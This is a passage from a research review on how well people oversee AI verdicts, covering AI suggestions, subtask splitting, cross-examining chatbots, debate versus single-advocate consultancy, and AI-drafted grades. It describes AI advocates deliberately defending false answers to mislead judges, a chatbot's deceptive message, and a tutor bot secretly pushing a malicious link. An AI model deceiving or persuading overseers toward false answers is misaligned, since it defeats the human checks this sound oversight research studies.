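A second suggestion can also mislead people. When the AI's verdict was right, people adopted one of the two suggestions 77% of the time but were correct only 60.9% of the time, so at least 16 in every 100 of these answers repeated a wrong suggestion. Overall, people rejected both suggestions in about a third of their answers, which is this experiment's closest measure of an override rate.

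Xu and colleagues suspect that people anchor on the first suggestion, giving it too much weight because they see it first. They looked at 20 questions that the group got wrong even though one of the suggestions was correct. Only seven of these came from BIG-Bench and GPQA, and in those the correct suggestion was often the second. But that is a small sample, and it is reasonable to favor the first suggestion if the AI lists its likelier answer first.

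The follow-up by Shi and colleagues, which shuffled the candidates and hid the AI's ranking, suggests that order isn't the whole explanation. When the AI's top-ranked candidate was wrong and another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about deception and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. The AI may have given better arguments for its top-ranked candidate.

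In one of their examples, which they chose because the effect was large, a chatbot told a user that "my demographic" was statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, presuming that the user was male. The chatbot then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters called the second message deceptive, which matched the answer key. The assisted raters saw both "deceptive" and "truthful" among the candidate answers, and two of the three chose "truthful".

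Among the questions where neither suggestion was right, Xu and colleagues found 18 that the assisted group still answered correctly and 15 that only the unassisted group answered correctly. The 15 included questions about what makes a cartoon caption funny, where people could have trusted their own sense of humor, and long logical expressions that a careful person can work out step by step. With the logical expressions, having a suggestion seems to have tempted people to skip the tedious part.

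Suggestions helped most when they were easy to check. A reader who has missed a detail in a long story can find it quickly once someone suggests what to look for. AI critics are based on the same assumption, which held better for stories than for puzzles, where checking an answer can take as long as finding it.

### Splitting the question into subtasks

The other kind of help was an earlier version of the sub-question method that Shi and colleagues tested. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the roughly one in five subtasks where its confidence was below 80%, and could comment on the rest. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into one, so the AI gave the final verdict.

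The table shows how many questions each method got right, using the majority vote of three people. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Source | Questions | No suggestions | Two suggestions | Subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
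| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Deception (three sources) | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

Subtasks worked well for chains of facts, such as finding a politician who took up a post in the year of two other events, where people could look up each fact separately. The apparently larger improvement on stories is weak evidence about human judgment, because the AI passed only 0.5% of those subtasks to people and the method got the same number right as the AI did alone.

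The method got all 17 deception questions wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to make a user click a malicious link while discussing gardening. GPT-5-mini turned this into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Someone guessing on yes/no questions would get about half right, so a score of zero suggests a fault in the method rather than careless people. On the other 105 questions, subtasks led to 36 correct answers, and unassisted people gave 34.

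The number of correct answers on GPQA fell from six to one. Most of these questions require an expert to weigh several constraints at once, which is hard to do when the question is split into subtasks. On some of them, the AI was at least 90% confident in every subtask and reached a wrong answer without any human input. The unassisted score may be inflated, though, because the correct answer was always listed first.

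Xu and colleagues describe an interface that displayed the AI's answer to each subtask. This contradicts their suggestion that subtasks carry less risk of over-reliance because people don't see the AI's answers. Hiding those answers therefore can't explain why there was little difference on questions the AI got wrong (20.5% compared with 19.3%).

### How much people could have added

Across the full test set of 952 questions, the AI was right on 68.9%, and the majority answer of unassisted people was right on 49.9%. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 85 questions (8.9%), while the AI was right and the people wrong on 27.9%. Confidence routing sent just nine of those 85 questions to people, because the AI was usually fairly confident in its mistakes.

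These proportions come from lay people using one small model. Specialists would probably have corrected more of the science answers, and a stronger model would have made fewer errors to correct. The study was also too small to measure the benefit of routing. The researchers estimated that it had only about a 5% chance of detecting the 0.4-point gain they observed.

### Questioning a chatbot

In a study by Bowman and colleagues, participants chatted with an assistant that Anthropic had built on a 52-billion-parameter model. They decided what to ask it and received no ready-made answers. One group answered exam questions from many subjects. Another had five minutes to answer a question about a story of around 5,000 words, which was too little time to read it.

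| Accuracy | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People questioning the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |

On both tasks, the person and the assistant together scored about ten points higher than the better of the two did alone. However, the figures for people come from only four participants per task, who answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it. The researchers excluded a fifth participant from each group for scoring far above the others unaided, at 84% and 89%. They wanted to study people who knew less than the model, but the exclusions make it harder to see when assistance fails to help.

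The participants developed ways of testing the assistant. They asked it for definitions and individual facts before mentioning the whole question, and one noted that this kept them from being primed to believe a false answer. They asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question and reset the chat between questions, because the assistant tended to stick to its earlier mistakes. With the stories, they asked for quotations and searched the text for them. Using quotations this way resembles the evidence-only help that worked for Jain and colleagues.

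Other differences from the experiment by Xu and colleagues could explain the better result. The questions were a random sample, whereas Xu and colleagues used those on which the AI was least confident. Participants also practiced on 100 questions and saw the correct answer after each, which let them learn when to trust the assistant. But their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves, so any such learning must have been early or slight.

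Cross-examination also failed at times. One question was which style of leadership had got the most work out of participants in a 1939 experiment. The correct answer was authoritarian leadership. A participant asked about the styles separately, with resets in between, but the assistant firmly denied that authoritarian leadership was correct, and the participant chose democratic leadership. Access to the assistant raised people's average confidence on exam questions from 54% to 80%, somewhat above their accuracy.

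### Deferring only when you don't know

The gain on exam questions may not have required people to question the AI much. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100 and uses the AI's answers for the rest. If the AI is right on 65% of those, the person will score about 75% without catching any errors in the AI's reasoning.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the conversations and found some support for this explanation. On exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the assistant. This doesn't show that questioning the assistant did harm, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations, but it suggests that much of the success came from questions people settled quickly. The explanation doesn't work for the stories, which participants had not read.

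The team then ran an experiment with questions on subjects people would know little about. It gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with two possible answers per question. Participants received the questioning strategies from the earlier experiment as advice and could chat freely with an OpenAI model whose own answers were right on three of the four questions.

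Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it, significantly below the model's 75%. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong. These figures imply that their final answers differed from the model's about 23% of the time, and that they were right in only about 41% of those cases. Figures from Si and colleagues imply a similar share for fact-checking, 43%.

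Not all of the 72 successes were overrides. In 20, the model gave arguments for the correct answer during the chat, although it had given the wrong answer when the researchers asked it beforehand. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. People can therefore sometimes catch an AI's error by questioning it, but Recchia and colleagues caution that this may not work with a model that is consistently wrong or good at deception.

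Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat. They did better than the rest on questions the model got wrong, though not significantly better overall. Because each question had only two possible answers, these participants always saw an argument for the correct one, whereas two suggestions for an open question could both be wrong.

Giving people more time and better pay didn't solve the problem. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions after reading GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time. They spent up to about 20 minutes per question researching online and scored 74%, or 73% when GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

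## Judging claims after hearing one AI advocate or two

The chatbots in the experiments by Bowman, Recchia and their colleagues gave wrong answers by mistake. In other experiments, researchers assign an adviser an answer to defend and see whether people believe it. The assigned answer is false about half the time. When a single AI defended a false answer about a claim related to COVID-19, people rejected that answer only 37% of the time. When two AIs argued against each other, people corrected their own mistakes about as often as after hearing one, but gave up right answers half as often.

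### Why a consultancy tests deference

In a consultancy, the judge sees two possible answers and usually questions an adviser, the consultant, over several rounds before choosing. A judge who rejects the consultant's answer overrides a prepared verdict.

Researchers choose when the consultant will argue for a wrong answer, so they don't have to wait for it to make mistakes. They can choose at random, so that these questions aren't harder than the ones where it argues for the right answer. A judge who always deferred to the consultant would get about half the answers right, however much they knew about the subject.

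In a debate, the judge has no single verdict to accept but can still defer to whichever advocate sounds more convincing. Each advocate can also reveal evidence that the other left out. This may matter more than simply having two arguments, since a case for each answer did little to help the raters studied by Jain and colleagues.

### Stories that the judges couldn't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a "worst-case variant" of training on human ratings. If raters can't tell true answers from false ones, this training may teach a model to sound truthful without being truthful. In consultancy, a consultant arguing for a false answer misleads the judge on purpose.

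The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. The advocates had the full text and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the 19 participants were student debaters, and six were members of the research team. Participants served as both advocates and judges.

Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% of the time after consultancies with people. Dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time, so if half of the consultants were honest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with the honest ones.

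With GPT-4 as the consultant, the pattern reversed. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the false answer but only 74% when it argued for the true one, so they wrongly rejected about a quarter of its true cases. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly, and that judges could tell which answer was right when they caught it in a lie but couldn't be sure it was honest when they didn't.

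In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a similar task with stronger AI advocates. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and software picked the one most likely to persuade. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Accuracy was 78% with a consultant (one advocate) and 88% with a debate (two advocates).

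Khan and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy in consultancies to consultants who argued for the false answer. Half of the consultants did, so an average accuracy of 78% means that judges rejected the false answer in between 56% and 78% of those cases. The researchers also tested AI judges, which became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive.

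In both studies, judges' most common mistake in a consultancy was failing to get the key quotations out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply them, so some of the benefit of debate comes from better access to the evidence rather than more careful judging. Arguments can even make judging worse. The AI judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Similarly, in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people did better with quotations alone when the AI's verdict was wrong.

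The story experiments can't show whether an AI talks people out of a correct view, because the judges had almost no opinion at the start. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began within five percentage points of even odds.

### Ten little-known developments

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded what people believed before and after hearing arguments from AI advocates. They collected 507 human judgments online about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and 3D-printed organs. Claude Opus 4.5 played every advocate, and each advocate had three turns of up to 100 words.

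In one question about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned them, constraining an existing market. The false statement was that it funded exploratory research, then lost interest because the flights weren't viable. In the debate, one advocate pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, while the other argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who heard only the second advocate would have had to think of Concorde without help.

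Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. Accuracy changed little with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The published percentages imply that 19 of the 92 debate judges moved from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Of the 80 consultancy judges, 16 moved from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong.

The debate group happened to start ten points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. It finished nine points ahead, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that debate judges ended up more accurate. The difference in how often judges abandoned right answers is clearer. Four of the 38 debate judges who started out right changed their minds, compared with 18 of the 41 in the consultancy group.

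These judges moved in both directions about equally often. They may have followed their consultant regardless of the truth, or they may have been guessing again. Separate results for true and false consultants would help distinguish these explanations, but Carro and colleagues don't report them.

Debate didn't fully overcome mistaken background beliefs. Before answering the specific question, each person said whether they thought the underlying development was real, for example whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Among those who were wrong about this, debate raised accuracy on the specific question from 20.0% to 44.4%, which is still worse than guessing. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance.

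### COVID-19 claims and prior beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, report what happened when the consultant, the single AI advocate, was right and when it was wrong. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical views to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the advocates and had access to reference sources. Participants could ask questions whether they heard one advocate or two.

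| Accuracy | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Skeptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| All judges | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |

Judges were ten percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. The advantage was 15 points for mainstream judges and about five for skeptical ones, though the advantage for skeptical judges wasn't statistically significant. The 896 sessions came from only 68 people, so they are weaker evidence than 896 independent sessions would be.

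The consultancy results can be divided by who was right at the start. The counts in the last column follow from the published percentages.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's answer | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 121 |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 69 |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 62 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 17 |

Judges accepted 183 of the 218 true cases (84%) and rejected 86 of the 230 false ones (37%). They overrode the consultant in 27% of sessions, and 71% of those overrides were correct. Both override figures are higher than in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, but the consultant was also wrong much more often than ChatGPT was in that experiment. It was wrong in just over half the sessions, so judges overrode it far too rarely.

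When the consultant argued for the false answer, accuracy fell from 61% before the session to 37% after it, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. When it argued for the true answer, accuracy rose from 62% to 84%. The first change took about 12 points off overall accuracy and the second added about 11, which is why consultancy seemed to make little difference.

Judges were more likely to switch to the consultant's answer when it was right. When only the consultant was right, 75% of judges switched, but when only the judge was right, the consultant still talked 51% of them out of the correct answer.

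In Rahman and colleagues' study, the judge ended up adopting the consultant's answer in 133 of the 223 sessions (60%) where the consultant disagreed with the judge's first answer. They write that disagreement with a consultant frequently triggers resistance, but these figures point more toward the opposite conclusion.

Skeptical judges rejected 47% of the false cases, compared with 29% for mainstream judges, and were only slightly more likely to reject a true case (18% compared with 14%). People who distrust official accounts of the pandemic may also be warier of a confident adviser. However, the difference in overall accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between individuals.

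Judges' success against a false case has varied widely across the experiments.

| Study and consultant | Judges right when the consultant's case was true | Judges right when it was false |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | about 88% (derived) | 60% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 87% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | 78% or more (derived) | 56–78% (derived) |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 84% (derived) | 37% (derived) |

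The low figure for COVID-19 claims probably has other causes besides the AI model. The judges in the story experiments had more training or practice, and one genuine quotation could settle a question. Scientific claims are harder to settle this way, because a consultant can often find a real study that seems to support the wrong side.

### Protecting right answers

Together, the two experiments that recorded first judgments show where debate helped. Rahman and colleagues call a change from a right judgment to a wrong one a harmful belief reversal. The shares below are calculated from the published figures.

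| Study and set-up | Right at first, wrong at the end | Wrong at first, right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |

In both experiments, people corrected their mistakes about as often after hearing one advocate as after hearing a debate between two, but they abandoned far fewer right answers after the debate.

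People changed their answers less often after a debate than after hearing one advocate. Harmful reversals fell, but corrections hardly did. If the opposing arguments had merely canceled out and left people with their first answers, corrections should have fallen too. People instead seem to have become more selective about when to change their minds, which is better evidence of judgment than a gain in overall accuracy would be.

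Among the COVID-19 judges, harmful reversals fell mainly in the mainstream group, who went from right to wrong in 22.9% of all consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates. For skeptical judges, the figures were about 15% and 11%, and the overall pattern of changes didn't differ significantly between the two set-ups.

People who were unsure at the start benefited most from hearing a debate rather than a consultancy. When judges started with the right answer but were at most 40% confident in it, they abandoned it 40.7% of the time after a consultancy and 11.8% of the time after a debate. When they were at least 70% confident, they abandoned it 26.7% of the time after a consultancy and 13.1% after a debate.

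Debate may help less if judges don't check what the advocates tell them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that in two of five pairings of models, the judge checked answers much less once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's objection as testimony to summarize. The judges were AI models, so this finding doesn't show whether human judges make the same mistake.

### More confident but no more accurate

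Consultancy made people more confident whether or not they were right. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after a consultancy, although fewer than half of the judges chose the right answer. After a debate, confidence rose from 58% to 68%, and accuracy also rose.

Among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0 points with a single AI consultant and 9.9 points with a debate between two AIs. These judges kept their answers, so counting overrides or reversals would miss the harm. A rater who is more certain of a wrong answer is less likely to look it up or ask a colleague.

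Rahman and colleagues also compared judges' confidence with their accuracy using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether they were right (1 for right and 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and always reporting 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they would have scored better by always reporting 50%.

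Judges' confidence was more informative after a debate. When Carro and colleagues pooled judges from several of their debate conditions, 61% were right overall, but 74% of those who were at least 75% confident were right. In Khan and colleagues' debate experiment with stories, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time. A company could use the confident judgments and send the rest for a second look, much as Jain and colleagues used an AI's confidence to decide which sentences people should check.

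### Discussion and voting

Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges do better together. After reading a debate, 127 people discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. Much like talking to a consultant, the discussion raised their confidence further, from 66% to 71%, without making them more accurate.

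Another 105 people discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Voting did better. The researchers took the judgments people had made before any discussion and sorted them into 72 sets of three, each from people who had read the same debate. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of the sets before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

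These were the largest gains in the study, but most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the vote. Roughly 59% of individual judges were already right after reading the debate, so combining their answers added perhaps four to seven points. The final majority score was almost identical to the 62.2% that individuals reached after discussion. Voting's main advantages are that it doesn't require a meeting and doesn't add unwarranted confidence.

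Voting added almost nothing in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, where everyone had seen the same AI suggestions. Judges of a debate may share fewer mistakes because they have read both sides, but neither study tested this.

### How far a consultant resembles an ordinary assistant

One objection to consultancy is that ordinary assistants aren't told to defend false answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that this can make consultancy artificially weak as a comparison for debate, and lets its AI advocates choose their own answers instead. Consultancy could exaggerate a normal assistant's error rate because its advocates defend false answers far more often than a good assistant gives them, and because they are told to persuade.

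The objection about how often the AI is wrong is correct. An overall accuracy of 60% with a consultant that is wrong half the time is weak evidence about accuracy with an assistant that is wrong one time in ten. But the separate rates for true and false answers are still useful. If judges accepted 84% of true answers and rejected 37% of false ones, as in the COVID-19 experiment, and the AI were right 90% of the time, the judges would be right on about 79% of items.

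That is much better than the 61% they managed before hearing from the consultant, but worse than the 90% they would get by always accepting the AI's verdict. At these rates, judges would improve on the AI's verdicts only if the AI were right less than about 70% of the time.

People would probably behave differently with such an assistant. They might accept more of its right answers, which would help. But they might also become less watchful after a long run of good answers and reject even fewer than 37% of the false ones.

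It is less clear whether instructions to persuade make an AI's errors harder to catch. A dishonest consultant can withhold evidence that an honestly mistaken assistant would reveal when asked. But AI models have often been bad at defending answers that conflict with what they know. In the story experiment, GPT-4's lies revealed that it was defending a wrong answer, and Khan and colleagues found that their AI advocates often conceded when they were assigned the wrong side. A sincerely mistaken assistant gives no such clue, so experiments that assign AIs false answers may overstate how well people catch errors.

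The main reply to the objection is that human oversight exists to resist false answers, and consultancy produces enough of them to measure how well people do so. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in a consultancy.

An AI that argues for a false answer is a realistic test for a company worried that its model might deliberately deceive people. Ordinary training could also make models more like consultants if it rewards them for winning approval. When Khan and colleagues selected consultants' arguments that appealed to an AI judge, persuasiveness increased more for false cases than for true ones.

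## Teachers and peer reviewers given AI-drafted marks

A teacher whose grading software has already filled in a mark can accept it by doing nothing, whereas judges in the debate and consultancy experiments had to choose an answer themselves. Tutors who checked an AI's marks on numerical coursework changed 34% of them, while instructors grading project reports changed 64% of an AI's scores and comments on the more subjective criteria. A trial with handwritten exams suggests that many such changes reflect ordinary differences between markers rather than clear errors by the AI.

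### Project reports and a tool built for editing

CoGrader is a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to draft scores and comments on student project reports. In *CoGrader*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it with 12 people who had taught or assisted on a master's course in data visualization. They refer to all 12 as instructors, but eight were PhD students with experience as teaching assistants. Each had 50 minutes to explore the tool and grade the same five reports from an earlier semester.

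The instructors chose the grading criteria and sorted them into two classes. For "Auto Grade" criteria, such as whether a report covered the required content, they could rely fully on the AI. For "Score Reference" criteria, such as innovation and creativity, the AI suggested a score and the instructor made the final judgment. Instructors adjusted or overrode an average of 64.09% of the AI's scores and comments on the Score Reference criteria.

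The 64% figure counts changes to scores and comments together, and Chen and colleagues don't define the smallest change that counted as an adjustment. Halving a score and rewording a sentence may both have counted, so some of the changes were probably amendments rather than rejections of the AI's grade. The paper gives no matching figure for the Auto Grade criteria, where instructors had more reason to defer. Nine of the 12 said they had checked most of the facts the AI cited for those criteria, and the other three said they had skipped minor matters such as grammar and formatting.

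CoGrader's design also encouraged instructors to make changes. The Score Reference label reminded them to review a criterion, and the AI's comments included excerpts from the student's report so that instructors could check the comments. When compiling feedback for students, the tool prioritized comments the instructor had written, then AI comments the instructor had edited, and used unedited AI comments only to fill gaps.

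Instructors also used edits to instruct the AI. They picked a strong report and a weak one as benchmarks, corrected the AI's marks on them, and had the AI regrade the other reports by comparison. On a seven-point scale, they rated the AI's first scores 4.9 for reliability and its regraded scores 6.1. Chen and colleagues don't separate changes made before regrading from changes made afterward, so the 64% may include many corrections to rough first drafts.

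On all five reports, the instructors' average score was within five points (out of 100) of the course's original mark. But the study had no group that graded without the tool, and Chen and colleagues don't report how close the AI's own scores were to the original marks, so we can't tell whether the instructors' changes made the grades more accurate.

The instructors didn't always agree on final grades. Two gave one report a C, and a third gave it an A−. Some of this variation may come from the AI, because instructors could choose different criteria and benchmarks. Two instructors recommended reading a summary of each report before seeing the AI's scores, so that instructors could form their own impression.

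Teachers quoted in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) also saw checking and revising the AI's feedback as part of their job. They liked getting a quick first draft, but only if it reflected what they expected of the class. One mathematics teacher said that otherwise they had to redo it.

### Numerical coursework

*PyEvalAI* (Wandel, Stotko and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer breakdown of what people changed. Twenty computer science students volunteered to use the paper's grading system while preparing for an exam in numerics, the study of how computers solve mathematical problems. They handed in 277 solutions, some mathematical derivations and some Python code. Mistral Large, an open-weight model, compared each solution with a sample solution and drafted a score and feedback. For some tasks it also had automatic test results. Human tutors then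 checked every solution and corrected the AI where they disagreed.

| | Feedback text kept | Feedback text changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Score kept** | 160 (57.8%) | 22 (7.9%) |
| **Score changed** | 24 (8.7%) | 71 (25.6%) |

Tutors therefore overrode the AI's score on 95 solutions, or 34.3%. They changed about the same share of the feedback texts. Pooling scores and texts, as Chen and colleagues did, also gives 34%, roughly half the CoGrader figure. The gap is unsurprising because the numerics tasks had sample solutions, while the CoGrader figure covers only criteria that instructors had set aside as needing their own judgment.

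When tutors changed a score, they also changed the feedback three quarters of the time. In these cases, they seem to have disagreed with the AI's account of the solution, not just the number of points. One recurring problem was that the AI gave full marks to a correct answer when the student hadn't shown the calculations.

The published spread of the differences implies that when tutors changed a score, they typically moved it by about 35% of the available points. This figure is a root-mean-square average, which gives extra weight to large changes. Increases and decreases almost canceled out, so the average difference was only 0.14% of the points. A teacher who looked only at the class average would not have noticed that the tutors disagreed with a third of the individual scores.

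Wandel and colleagues treated the tutors' final scores as correct, so every override counts as an improvement. The tutors also didn't record their own scores before seeing the AI's, so some of the 182 AI scores they kept may be ones they found acceptable but wouldn't have given on their own.

How much teachers have to change the AI's marks also depends on how strictly it grades, which they can partly control through their instructions. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) compared marks from six AI models with human marks on a discrete mathematics exam. Nobody used the AI's marks for grading, so the comparison measures disagreement rather than overrides. Instructing the models to give partial credit more generously brought all six closer to the human marks on individual questions.

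But smaller disagreements didn't always mean better grading. With the more generous instructions, the average error in Gemini 3.1 Pro's total scores fell from 12.7 points to 8.0, but their correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. A teacher would have had smaller corrections to make, but it would have been harder to tell from the AI's marks which students had done better.

### Exams that a person had already marked

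For *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026), who teaches computer graphics at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia, marked 35 handwritten midterm papers before seeing any AI marks. This avoided the problem of a missing first judgment. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then marked the papers independently, using the Claude Opus 4.6 model and the same answer key. AlGhamdi compared the two sets and re-examined differences of half a mark or more. Because an initial human mark existed, this review could overturn either AlGhamdi's mark or Claude Code's.

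In the 20 papers that AlGhamdi used to measure agreement, 116 of the 440 marks (26%) differed by at least half a mark. The review log contains 19 cases:

| Result of the review | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Settled for the AI | 8 | AlGhamdi had given no credit for a brief explanation, then accepted that it was partly right |
| Settled for the human | 8 | Claude had given full credit for the right vocabulary without an explanation |
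| A mark set independently of the AI's | 3 | A student had drawn the correct shape in the wrong plane |

The original human mark stood in all eight cases settled in the human's favour, though AlGhamdi counts seven of them as overrides of the AI and one as a confirmation of the human mark. The three marks in the last row all came from one student's drawings. For one of these marks, both markers had given zero and AlGhamdi raised it to a half, so 18 of the 19 cases began as disagreements.

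Five of the seven overrides involved what AlGhamdi calls keyword matching. The exam asked how grayscale values in an image control a material's appearance, such as how rough it looks. One student described what the images looked like without explaining how the software that draws the scene uses the values. Claude gave the answer full marks because it contained terms such as "smooth" and "rough". AlGhamdi gave it zero, which became the final mark.

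The other two overrides came from Claude misreading the page. One student had circled the correct option in a multiple-choice question, then crossed it out and circled a wrong one, but Claude gave credit for the first circle. On another question, the same student had correctly drawn two separate lines, but Claude read them as one continuous line and marked the answer wrong.

AlGhamdi's own errors mostly came from marking too strictly. On one question, students had to distinguish a monitor's refresh rate from the rate at which a computer produces images. AlGhamdi had given an answer half a mark because one of its two definitions was less detailed, but on a second reading agreed with Claude that it deserved full marks.

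Claude gave the higher mark in 17 of the 18 disagreements. Before the review, Claude's total scores out of 20 averaged 1.13 marks above AlGhamdi's. The corrections reduced the gap to 0.68 marks.

The even split is a reason not to simply replace an AI's mark with one's own. If AlGhamdi had done so in the 16 cases where the review favored one mark over the other, half of the overrides would have been mistakes. With yes/no verdicts, that would have left accuracy unchanged. But marks can be wrong by different amounts, and Claude's errors were somewhat larger than AlGhamdi's. The 16 overrides would have removed six marks of error and introduced four, a small improvement.

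AlGhamdi left nearly 100 of the 116 disagreements as they were because the review hadn't shown that either mark was wrong. Two competent markers can reasonably differ by half a mark on a written answer. A tutor who sees only the AI's mark may change it whenever they would have given a different one, and each change counts as an override. The 34% in the PyEvalAI study could include many such changes, since Wandel and colleagues didn't measure how much human tutors disagree.

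The main weakness of the review is that AlGhamdi was both one of the two markers and the judge, and knew which marks were whose. People tend to defend their first judgment, but AlGhamdi conceded half of the 16 cases, so this tendency doesn't seem to have decided the outcome. Claude's marks may also have persuaded AlGhamdi to be too generous. A second examiner who didn't know where each mark came from could have tested both possibilities.

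Even experts' questions can have more than one right answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. After the final runs, the researchers found that two of the problems didn't fully specify their conventions, so the grading key allows for the different conventions the agents used.

Chen, Wandel and AlGhamdi didn't randomly assign graders to work with or without the AI's marks, so their studies can't show how much a drafted mark shifts the grader's final mark toward it. Experiments with suggested labels in crowd annotation test this more directly.

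### Rating a paper from an AI's critique

Peer reviewers of scientific papers have no answer key, and they often disagree about a paper's quality. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* includes a small demonstration with a paper that the machine learning conference ICLR rejected in 2025. The original four reviewers rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8 on a scale where 5 is just below the threshold for acceptance and 6 is just above it. The researchers had ChatGPT-5.1 write a detailed critique without a rating, and four new people using the critique rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6.

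The researchers suggest that the critique may have anchored everyone near the borderline by listing so many strengths and weaknesses. If so, an AI can bring people's ratings closer together without proposing a rating itself. But closer ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, because all four people could have copied the same omission or misplaced emphasis from the critique.

When the researchers asked ChatGPT to rate the paper from its critique, it gave an 8. The four human raters read the same critique without seeing that rating, and all of them rated the paper lower. People can apparently accept an AI's list of strengths and weaknesses but weigh them quite differently.

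One paper is very weak evidence. The researchers chose it partly because the original reviewers disagreed so much, so four new reviewers would probably have disagreed less even without an AI. None of the new reviewers rated the paper without the critique, so there is no baseline for comparison. The two groups also had different information. The original ratings date from after the authors had responded to the reviews, whereas the new reviewers saw no response, and only two of them consulted the paper itself.

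All four found the task easier than writing a normal review. Three thought the method improved the quality of their work. The fourth, who had consulted the paper, thought it reduced the quality and worried that the critique could be biased.

### The randomized trial at ICLR

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, ran a far larger experiment at the same conference. They randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews to receive AI feedback. The system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, commented on vague criticisms, apparent misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks. For example, it might point a reviewer to a section of the paper that already answered their question. It had no access to the reviewer's scores and did not suggest any.

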